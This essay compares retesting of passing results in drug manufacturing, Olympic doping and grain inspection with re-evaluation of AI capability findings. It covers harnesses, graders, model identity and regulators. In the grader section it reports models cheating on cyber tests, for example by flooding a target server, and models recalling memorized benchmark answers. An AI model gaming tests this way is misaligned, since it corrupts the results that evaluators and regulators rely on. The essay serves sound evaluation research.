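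The government wanted a batch to fail after any single result outside the specification, unless the firm could show that the result was invalid. Its expert accepted that a batch would then fail even if only one tablet in a million did. Wolin called that extreme. An analyst may have miscalculated or used the wrong reference standard, and such mistakes have nothing to do with the drug's quality.

When an investigation could not explain a failure, Barr had two more analysts retest the same sample. If both results passed and the average of all three was within the limits, Barr released the batch. Wolin held that two passes out of three were not enough to release the batch.

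The arithmetic supports Wolin. If errors are independent and normally distributed, Barr's rule would raise a borderline batch's chance of release from 50% to about 60%. The opinion cites an FDA inspector's testimony that passing three of four tests, or five of six, would not overcome a failure, but that passing seven of eight might. After one failure, a borderline batch has less than a 1% chance of passing seven more tests, whereas a good batch that fails only one test in 100 has a 93% chance. If only two more passes were required, the chances would be 25% and 98%, so many borderline batches would be released.

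Wolin also restricted when firms could retest. Before a retest, the analyst and a supervisor must check the notebook, the calculations and the instrument, and write down what they checked. The firm's procedure must set a stopping point in advance, because retesting "cannot continue ad infinitum". To draw a new sample from the batch, a firm generally needs evidence that the first one was unrepresentative, for example because a worker took tablets only from the start of the production run.

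An article in the trade magazine BioPharm International calls the court's conclusions "peculiar" and argues that, together with the FDA's later actions, they turned a minor quality-control problem into a major one. But it also describes testing a batch until one sample passes as the most significant abuse of statistics in this area, which Wolin's stopping point directly limits.

### Explaining a failure before setting it aside

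The FDA's current advice to manufacturers is *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), which revised guidance from 2006. The guidance is not binding, though the regulations it explains are. It uses the term "testing into compliance" for repeating a test until it passes and then ignoring the failures. To prevent this, firms should set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it after seeing results.

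The investigation has two phases. Laboratory staff first look for their own mistakes, using the original solutions if they still have them. For example, they can inject the same solution again if they suspect a temporary fault in the instrument. If they find no error, the firm reviews how it made the batch and may order retests. A second analyst, at least as experienced as the first, often does some of these.

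A firm may invalidate a failing result only if someone observed and documented an event during the test that can reasonably explain the failure. Otherwise the failing result stays on the record, and the firm has to consider it together with any passing results.

The FDA gives the example of a drug that must contain 90% to 110% of the labelled amount. A first result of 89 and retests of 90 and 91 average 90, which is within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm that the drug is weak. Results of 80, 85 and 105 have the same average and suggest that the test itself may be unreliable. The firm should not rely on the average in either case.

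In another example, the first result is 89.5 and seven retests all fall between 98.8 and 99.1. The firm might release this batch if a full investigation finds nothing else wrong, even though nobody has explained the 89.5. This seems right because the first result is almost 90 standard deviations below the average of the retests. Ordinary scatter can't account for that, and an unnoticed laboratory mistake is much more likely. But the retests all use the original sample, so the firm also needs other evidence that the rest of the batch is sound.

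Passing results get less scrutiny than failing ones. The FDA advises caution about a result that is low but within the limits, because the firm may have made the batch incorrectly or the drug may become too weak before its expiry date. But a passing result of 90.5 does not trigger the compulsory investigation that a failing result of 89.5 does. A later failure in another batch can reopen a passing result, because federal rules extend the investigation to other batches that may have the same fault. If a batch of an approved drug fails a test after distribution, the firm normally has three working days to alert the FDA.

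### Olympic samples that failed years later

Anti-doping bodies retest stored samples to look for wrong passes. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored samples from every Games since Athens 2004. Authorities originally had eight years to bring a case based on these samples, and the 2015 World Anti-Doping Code extended the limit to ten.

Re-analysis of 1,053 of the 4,800 samples from Beijing 2008 led to 65 doping cases (IOC, 2017). For London 2012, the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) reports 73 violations from 2,727 samples, and the IOC withdrew 31 medals as a result. These rates, 6.2% for Beijing and 2.7% for London, can't be applied to all Olympic athletes because officials chose samples from sports and countries where they thought doping was more likely.

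Laboratories found these cases mainly because their methods had improved. Six months after Beijing, they tested stored blood serum for CERA, a newer form of EPO, and the IOC sanctioned five athletes after that first round. Most of the later cases involved anabolic steroids. Chemists had discovered long-term metabolites, breakdown products that stay detectable in urine for longer after an athlete stops taking a steroid. Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues, in *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations that have impacted medal results*, report that 90% of the 142 positive samples they counted from Athens, Beijing and London contained steroid breakdown products. They infer that the athletes had stopped taking the drugs early enough to pass the tests then in use.

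By 2020, doping cases had affected 40 medal-winning results from the London Olympics, but authorities had identified only two of them at the time of the Games. Repeating the old test would therefore have caught few of these athletes, however carefully the laboratory did it.

The programme for Rio 2016 has produced fewer cases so far. In January 2026 the International Testing Agency (2026) reported a total of ten positive results from samples that laboratories had originally reported as negative, and it announced another in March. The athletes can still contest the result by asking for a B analysis, just as someone who failed during the Games could. The International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov* reports a decision of 18 September 2026 about a sample from 12 August 2016 given by Daurov, a Belarusian who had finished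 fifteenth.

The programme's value as a deterrent is less clear. Athletes knew from 2004 that authorities could re-analyse their samples, and the CERA cases proved it in 2009, but Kolliari-Turner and colleagues counted 28 London medallists who were later caught through re-analysis. They note that some authors take this as a sign of weak deterrence. The count is poor evidence either way, because nobody knows how many athletes were deterred. But the delay probably doesn't help, since authorities took an average of 6.8 years to announce violations by medallists caught through re-analysis.

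### Grain inspection and workplace drug tests

In US grain inspection, any "interested person" can challenge a passing result. The Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 800* defines the term as anyone with a contract or other financial interest in the grain, including the seller, the buyer and the carrier. A buyer can therefore contest a grade that seems too high, just as a seller can contest one that seems too low.

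The office that did the original inspection can review it, a field office of the Federal Grain Inspection Service can hear an appeal, and the service's Board of Appeals and Review can review the appeal result. Under the 2008 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, staff who took part in an earlier inspection could work on the appeal only if nobody else qualified was available.

Borderline grain is more likely to fail when both sides can contest a result than when only the seller can. Suppose that whoever dislikes the latest result always takes the next step, and that each new result replaces the last. The grain then fails half the time, however many steps there are. If only the seller could contest a result, and the first pass were final, the three steps would cut the risk of failing to 6%.

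Reinspection results normally replace the original ones. But when inspectors have found part of a shipment inferior, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certificating reinspection and review of weighing results* requires the two results for that part to be averaged, unless they differ by more than two standard deviations. If that means the standard deviation of a single inspection, two equally good and independent inspections would differ by more than this about 16% of the time.

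The buyer's right may be less useful in practice than the seller's, because officials must receive a request for reinspection before the grain leaves the place where they first inspected it. A distant buyer may not have seen the grain by then.

In US transport workers' drug tests, a negative result is normally final. The employer has no right to have the second bottle tested, so a worker who passes only because the laboratory's measurement was slightly too low stays cleared. An employer who still suspects drug use has to wait for an occasion to test a new specimen.

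This is partly because of scale. Retesting just 1% of the negative results would mean about 71,000 extra analyses a year, roughly six times the highest official estimate of how many workers request a retest. An old urine sample would also be poor evidence of whether someone is fit to drive today. The law treats an athlete's old sample differently because the medal still depends on it.

### The case for finality

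People need to be able to rely on a pass, because manufacturers ship products, athletes sign sponsorship contracts and others make plans based on it. The possibility of re-analysis creates uncertainty for everyone whose sample is in storage, including honest athletes. Critics cited by Kolliari-Turner and colleagues say that re-analysis turns live sport into "meaningless spectacles" because nobody knows for years who won, but that is an exaggeration, since about 97% of the re-analysed London samples produced no violation.

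Storing and re-analysing samples also costs money. Before the Tokyo Games, the IOC approved up to $5 million just to store pre-Games samples that other organisations had collected, according to its *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*.

A more serious objection is that an authority could keep retesting a compliant party until it fails, just as a manufacturer could keep retesting a product until it passes. If one failure is enough, and each independent test wrongly fails a compliant party 5% of the time, the party has a 19% chance of failing over four tests and a 40% chance over ten. Even a party that passes them all has to spend time and money responding.

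### Reopening a pass

The case for reopening a passing result is strongest when the second test can detect something that the first could not. Repeating the same test on the same material mostly adds another chance that random error will change the verdict. The test for long-term metabolites was different because it could detect what earlier testing was known to miss.

Reopening is also easier to justify when a wrong pass does serious harm. Patients may still be taking a weak drug from a batch that passed. In sport, much of the damage is already done, because an athlete who lost to a doper may eventually get the medal but not the prize money, sponsors or ceremony. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues mention an athlete who received an Olympic gold medal nine years late, in an airport food court.

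Requiring new evidence for a retest can prevent most of the harassment while still allowing corrections of this kind. The IOC's practice comes close to this because each analysis uses up some of the stored urine, so the committee prefers to wait for a new test unless it has specific intelligence about a group of athletes. Wolin similarly required manufacturers to have evidence, not just suspicion, before replacing a sample that had failed. The FDA also sets no limit on testing a rejected batch to find out why it failed, which is sensible because those tests aren't meant to reverse the rejection.

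Once a time limit on retesting has passed, everyone can rely on the result. *The trouble with Ostarine*, an article from the Sports Integrity Initiative, quotes IOC rules that required all means of identifying the athletes to be destroyed after eight years. A pass then became final even if a better test was developed later, because the sample could no longer be matched to an athlete.

A four-year limit would have missed 60 of the 65 Beijing cases, which came from re-analyses in 2016, the last year allowed. The other five came from 2009. But a longer limit can also lead officials to wait longer before retesting. In 2017 the IOC wanted to keep most of the remaining London samples until nearer the eight-year mark, in case better tests appeared. If officials always wait for the best available method, extending the limit from eight years to ten may simply delay many re-analyses by two years, and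 honest athletes who finished behind a doper will wait longer for their medals.

A different weakness of demanding new evidence is that the party that passed may hold most of it. The FDA learned of Barr's failed tests because its inspectors could enter the company's laboratories and read the records there.

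## What would count as a second sample of an AI model?

An AI model that writes text or code is a computer file, mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who holds the file can copy it exactly, and testing a copy leaves the original unchanged. The two sides in a dispute about what a model can do therefore never run out of material to test, as they often do with urine, breath or sausages. But the result of a test depends on much more than the file, so the two sides have to agree on what the retest should keep the same.

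Developers, government institutes and independent groups test what AI models can do. A capability finding is a conclusion that a model can do something (positive) or cannot (negative). Testers typically give the model a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and report the share it solves.

### What goes into a score

A second sample of a model would first need to have the same weights as the original. A developer may have several versions of a model with similar names, and a hosting company may run a quantized copy, with weights rounded to save memory. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing results for its Llama 4 model from an internal build instead of the public one. If they were right, a retest of the public model could have given a different score even if both measurements were accurate.

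A model's answers also vary by chance. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally picks each one at random from those it calculates to be likely. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 computer-security tasks. One model solved 39 of the tasks on some attempts but not all, and the second did the same on 45.

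The harness is the software around the model that sets its tools, memory and instructions during a test. The tasks are a selection from those the evaluator could have set. The grader decides whether an answer is right and may be a program, a person or another AI model.

Finally, the evaluator limits how much computing the model may use on each task. When Seah and colleagues doubled the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million, they saw almost no extra successes. But the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *Updates on AISI's work* that raising such limits changes models' measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, so a limit that was high enough for 2025 models may stop a newer model before it can finish a task.

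A retest can change any of these components, and each change exposes different errors:

| Retest | Errors it can expose | Errors that usually remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with nothing changed | Luck in sampling, a temporary fault such as a lost connection | Unrepresentative tasks, a poor harness, a faulty grader |
| New tasks | A lucky or unlucky selection, answers the model saw in training | A poor harness, a grading method with the same fault |
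| New harness or larger budget | Lost memory, missing tools, a limit that stopped the model early | Unrepresentative tasks, a faulty grader |
| New grader | Correct answers marked wrong, cheating marked right | Anything that went wrong before the model answered |
| New evaluator | Slips in code and settings | Faults in a benchmark that both evaluators use |

Changing the grader takes the least work of the five, because a new grader can mark the answers saved from the first test. A retest that changes everything shares the least error with the first test, but if the results differ, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Changing one component at a time is slower but can identify the cause.

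### A score of 55% on 200 tasks

Suppose a rule applies to any model able to solve half of a class of tasks, and a model solves 110 out of 200, or 55%. The standard error, the typical size of the error in such a score, is √(0.55 × 0.45/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The score is therefore only 1.4 standard errors above the threshold. A model whose true success rate on such tasks was 45% would score over 50% about 8% of the time.

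Now suppose that differences between tasks account for 80% of the variance, because the model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. A second run on the same tasks repeats that part of the error, so the correlation ρ between the two runs' errors is 0.8. If the second run uses 200 new tasks of the same kind instead, ρ is zero.

| | Same 200 tasks again | 200 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
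| Standard error of the average of both results | 3.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Typical gap between the two results | 2.2 points | 5.0 points |
| Chance that the second result is below 50%, given only the first score of 55% | 1% | 16% |
| Chance that a model with a true rate of 45% exceeds 50% both times | 4% | 0.6% |

If a developer disputes the finding and gets only a rerun, the rerun will almost certainly confirm the finding, whether or not it is right. A hundred reruns would reduce the standard error only to about 3.15 points, and they would agree closely mostly because they used the same tasks.

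This assumes that the rule concerns the whole class of tasks. If it concerns only those 200, the choice of tasks adds no error. The standard error then falls to 1.6 points, the score is more than three standard errors above the threshold, and a rerun is the right check. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as AI 800-3 by the US standards institute, NIST, calls performance on the fixed set benchmark accuracy and performance on all similar tasks generalized accuracy. NIST notes in its summary, *New Report*, that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If the rule is only "scores above 50%", the parties can dispute which accuracy it means.

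The 80% in the example is invented, but evaluators can estimate the real share by running each task several times. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and fitted a statistical model that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The shares vary a lot. A group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple data tables and a set about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their success varied more across the table questions. A rerun would therefore be a weaker check on the table score than on the logic score. The method depends on more assumptions than a simple average, though evaluators can test some of them.

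New tasks can also change the result of a retest if they are not as hard as the old ones. The supply of new tasks runs out, because a developer may train later models on any task that becomes public. AI testers therefore need to keep tasks sealed and ration their use.

### The ARC-AGI-3 dispute

The best-documented dispute over an AI score concerns the harness. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, and the foundation set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. The foundation's harness gives every model the same minimal interface.

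OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) that the result puzzled it because the same model had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. Its staff reviewed records of the model's attempts and found two causes in the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the working it writes before it answers, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters.

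OpenAI then ran the games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

This is convincing as a diagnosis because the model and the games stayed the same and the gain was far larger than the few points by which scores normally vary between runs. It does not replace the official 7.8%, which came from a semi-private set of games that only the foundation and the model's host see. ARC Prize describes the public games as the harder of the two sets in its testing policy, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on them even in the official harness. Luck might explain that, or the public games may have been in the model's training data.

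According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize said it used a standardized approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The fairness of that approach was disputed because ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's Claude already had. François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, said a harness built for the benchmark was off limits, but general settings open to every customer were acceptable. He admitted that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but could accept that if testers reported the settings and the cost.

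In September the foundation tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

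The effort setting hardly affected the score in the provider's harness, which retains reasoning and uses compaction. In the standard harness, it changed the score by up to 45 points, and not always in the expected direction. The better results were also cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, and the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

The foundation treats the two figures as measuring different things and did not declare either the true one. The standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the provider's harness shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. The foundation now labels and publishes the two figures separately. Many people still compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the scores came from different harnesses. TNW made the same comparison but later gave the fair one as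 62.7% against 7.8%.

Keeping both figures was the right decision. OpenAI's retest did not show that the foundation had measured anything incorrectly, just as a laboratory that uses a stronger acid cannot refute a chromium result that the law defines by a weaker acid. But the retest did show that 7.8% was not the limit of what the model could do. A threshold based on a score should therefore name the harness, or at least the purpose that decides which harness to use.

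Chollet's distinction between general settings and custom-built harnesses is workable for ranking models. Without it, custom harnesses could keep pushing scores up. According to TNW, one from the chipmaker Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The distinction suits safety tests less well, because someone who wants to misuse a model can build a harness to do it.

The foundation uses a single run, so nobody can tell from the published score how much luck contributed. Its policy also caps spending at $10,000 a run, but the Astra runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. A retester who kept to the cap might get a lower score because they stopped sooner.

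### Graders that reject right answers

A faulty grader is a clear case of shared error, because it marks the same correct answer wrong every time. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 repairs to real software. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and tests that it cannot see check whether the repair works. OpenAI released it in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems and removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

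OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check, covering 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For one problem, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for additional repairs that were not in the description.

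The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that models tended to fail. But those 82 problems alone are 16% of the benchmark. If none of them had a fair solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

More runs could not have revealed these flaws, as the 64 runs of o3 show, and neither could another evaluator using the same tests. People had to read the problems to find them, which is closer to a documentary review than to a retest, and even the three experts in 2024 had missed them.

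The audit also found that models had memorized some problems, which raises their scores. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the official repair or details of the description for at least some problems, so it must have been trained on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description left out, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the software's release notes. Unfair tests lower scores, so an overall score can look reasonable while containing both errors.

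OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems. It significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that date are not repeats of the same measurement.

Graders can also accept answers they should reject. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched records of the center's past tests for cheating. In at least 4.8% of the records from CAISI's internal version of a test called CVE-Bench, a model had succeeded by cheating. The models had crashed the target server with a flood of requests instead of exploiting the weakness they were meant to find. Rates on two public benchmarks were 0.3% or less. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber ability. A model may cheat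 the same way in a rerun and get the same score, so the records need to be read before anyone orders a rerun.

When one AI model grades another, replacing the grader with a different AI model may not help much. Seah and colleagues describe an exercise in which two AI judges decided whether models had behaved safely. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one judge disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages the judges were too lenient. The reviewers could see the judges' verdicts, which may have swayed them, so the real disagreement could be larger.

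### Tests by several national institutes

In late 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same school mathematics problems. SG AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that their first results differed by more than five percentage points, although all three used the same general method. The teams shared code and records and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long that text could be. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the American institute.

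The British result was 94.8%, which differed from the American one by 1.6 points. That is about twice what the two stated uncertainties combined would allow, so some real difference probably remained. Still, the exercise is good evidence for using a new evaluator, because Singapore's team could have rerun its own code many times and got about 90% each time. It also supports sharing records, because no one could tell from the scores alone whose software was at fault.

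On a reading test, each institute deliberately wrote its own instructions. The US institute told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the prompt. The model scored 82.7% in its test, compared with 77.5% in Singapore's and 73.3% in the UK's. This effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation. None of the three scores was a mistake, so a threshold of 80% would have produced conflicting verdicts that checking for errors could not resolve. The rule would have to specify how much elicitation to use.

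For the cybersecurity part of the 2025 exercise, the institutes agreed on settings in advance and then varied them one at a time. Most changes made little difference, but the choice of benchmark made a very large one. This suggests that small differences between harnesses matter little, though the evidence comes from only two models and a few variations. The models also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, and another institute using the same environment would meet the same faults.

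A joint test isn't necessarily a retest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives one set of results from both institutes for a Chinese model, so there are no separate findings to compare. A second test might have led to a different conclusion. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, there is a 35% chance that ten new attempts would all fail, and a second team might then report that the model could not complete the attack.

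### Proving that it is the same model

An athlete can check the seal and the number on a sample bottle. The equivalent for a model is a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. If both evaluators have the weights, they can compare hashes. But most of the strongest models are available only through an API, which lets evaluators send questions and receive answers while the weights stay with the provider. Evaluators then have to trust the provider or look for signs that the model has been swapped.

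It is hard to tell from a model's outputs whether a provider has substituted another model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned off the randomness in two models and sent 100 prompts to several providers and to their own copies. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software, so a mismatch does not prove a substitution. Programs trained to recognize a model's style did no better than guessing when the substitute was a quantized copy. Comparing the probabilities that a model gives to each token worked better, but not every provider reveals them, and the evaluator needs the original weights.

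Methods have improved since. The test in *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models differ. It detected all 155 substitutions in one experiment and 60 in another, with no false alarms in 46 honest cases. With that few honest cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 6%. The method compares a suspect service with the developer's official one, so on its own it would not reveal that the official model had changed since the first test. An evaluator could guard against that by saving the questions and answers from the first test.

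*API-TAIL* (2026) raises the opposite problem. An honest provider may serve the right model in a different configuration from the evaluator's, and a test with only one reference setup will wrongly flag this as cheating. The parties therefore need to agree which configurations count as the same model. This also affects openly published models, because ARC Prize uses another company's service when the developer does not offer one.

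Secure hardware gives stronger proof. Some processors contain a sealed-off area that the machine's owner can't inspect or alter, and the chip signs a statement of what ran inside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such an area to tie a test result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, without either side revealing its secrets to the other. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a similar design that hashes the weights once at startup and refers to that hash in later statements.

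Schnabl and colleagues had to use a small, quantized model in their prototype. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. The quantized model scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, 7.5 points below the unquantized model's 58.9%. That gap could decide a case, although Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a certified quantized copy can stand in for the full model. Newer hardware should reduce the problem. When Cai and colleagues ran a small model on a graphics processor with this protection, the protection slowed it by less than 3% while it handled many simultaneous requests.

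A matching hash proves which weights ran but not that the test was fair, since the chip will sign a result even if the grader is faulty. The first evaluator must therefore also record the other components of the test. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a way to do this for public agencies that use AI to score grant applications. Before scoring begins, the agency signs a public list of hashes for the model, the scoring rules, the prompt and the software, and a tamper-evident log records the date. A list for capability tests would also need the tasks, the temperature, the token limit and the number of runs. Private tasks could stay secret, because publishing a hash commits the evaluator to them without revealing them.

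## Who could re-evaluate a disputed AI result, and on what terms?

Hashes can show that two evaluators tested the same model, but the second evaluator still needs access to the model, tasks new to the model, a lot of computing power and people who can build a good harness. The main candidates for this role are government institutes, the European Commission, private evaluators and rival developers. None of them has an established role in settling disputes over AI results like the Government Chemist's role in food disputes.

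### CAISI and the DeepSeek V4 evaluation

CAISI, the American testing centre, gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes a result can presumably stop cooperating. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, so it can measure capabilities that the safeguards would hide.

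CAISI doesn't need a developer's agreement to test a model that anyone can download. In April 2026 it ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models and performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek had reported that the model performed as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

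| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private puzzles | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench, private programming tasks | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, computer security | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience, science problems | 72% | 74% |
| Three mathematics contests, average | 94% | 96% |

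Almost all of the gap comes from the benchmarks in the top three rows. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, and if that applies to the nine benchmarks used here, those three account for half of the overall score. DeepSeek can't rerun two of them because the tasks are secret, and CAISI built the third.

One explanation is that DeepSeek trained on the public benchmarks or reported only those that favored it. Another is that CAISI used a harness or token limit that lowered the model's scores. CAISI admits that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for similar reasons. It also estimated the security score from a subset of the tasks.

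CAISI did take good precautions. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty setup. The GPQA-Diamond check covers question answering, so it would not reveal a problem in the harness for longer programming and security tasks. But DeepSeek V4 was also 17 points behind on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of self-contained puzzles, so a poor harness for long tasks can't explain the whole gap.

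CAISI published its evaluation without a response from DeepSeek and did not describe how DeepSeek could submit one. DeepSeek, or anyone else with enough hardware, can rerun the public benchmarks. Testing CAISI's main finding would require a third party with its own private tasks, preferably run in two harnesses, one chosen by each side.

American testing has since become more secretive. In a letter of 26 June, US Senator Ted Budd (2026) described an executive order signed on 2 June that sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, run the process and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides when to share an assessment with developers and researchers. Budd also cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, and asked the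 administration to let CAISI publish where possible.

A developer can't contest a finding it never sees, just as Plumrose could not contest sausage tests it had not heard about. A developer also wouldn't know what a retest had to show if it didn't know the criteria. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, states that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria, though the paper names no blocked model.

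### The UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute is the obvious choice to check CAISI's work, because it has comparable skills and answers to a different government. It is a research body, not a regulator, and like CAISI it needs developers' consent to access unreleased models.

The two institutes are less independent of each other than the laboratories in a metal contract. They have published joint results, and CAISI ran its longer tasks for DeepSeek V4 with Inspect, which the UK institute created. If Inspect mishandled the model's output, a British retest with the same software would probably repeat the error. DeepSeek might also doubt that an institute run by an American ally was a neutral umpire, however good its work.

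### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when a provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through an API or by other means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts. It can fine a provider that refuses, and under Article 93 it can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

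Article 94 gives providers the same procedural rights that EU law gives sellers of ordinary products. The Commission must explain its decision and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply before it acts. In urgent cases it can act first and hear the provider afterwards. A provider can submit its own test results in its reply, but none of these articles entitles it to a second evaluation. A food business has a stronger right under EU law, since it can at least have its own expert review the records of a failed test.

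Article 52 covers the "systemic risk" label, which brings extra duties such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including evaluations of its capabilities. The provider of a model designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal.

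The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. This requirement suits a provider whose model has been overtaken by newer ones, but it is hard to meet for a provider who believes the original evaluation was wrong, because the error would already have existed when the decision was made. That provider would have to persuade the Commission that a fresh test result counts as a new reason, or ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, normally within two months. The Act leaves the detailed conduct of evaluations to implementing rules, which would be a natural place for a right to the records and a second test.

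### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator funded by donations, has done the closest thing to counter-analysis in AI so far by repeatedly checking Anthropic's own findings about the risks of its models. The roles differ from those in sport or food, because the developer made the first finding, the finding was reassuring, and the developer invited the check.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR mostly reviewed documents,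 which is a good way to catch this kind of mistake.

A sharper disagreement followed in the autumn. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in its August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR read a private version that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic's central estimate as just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

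Nobody can measure the speed of research well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording made the result look safer than it was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

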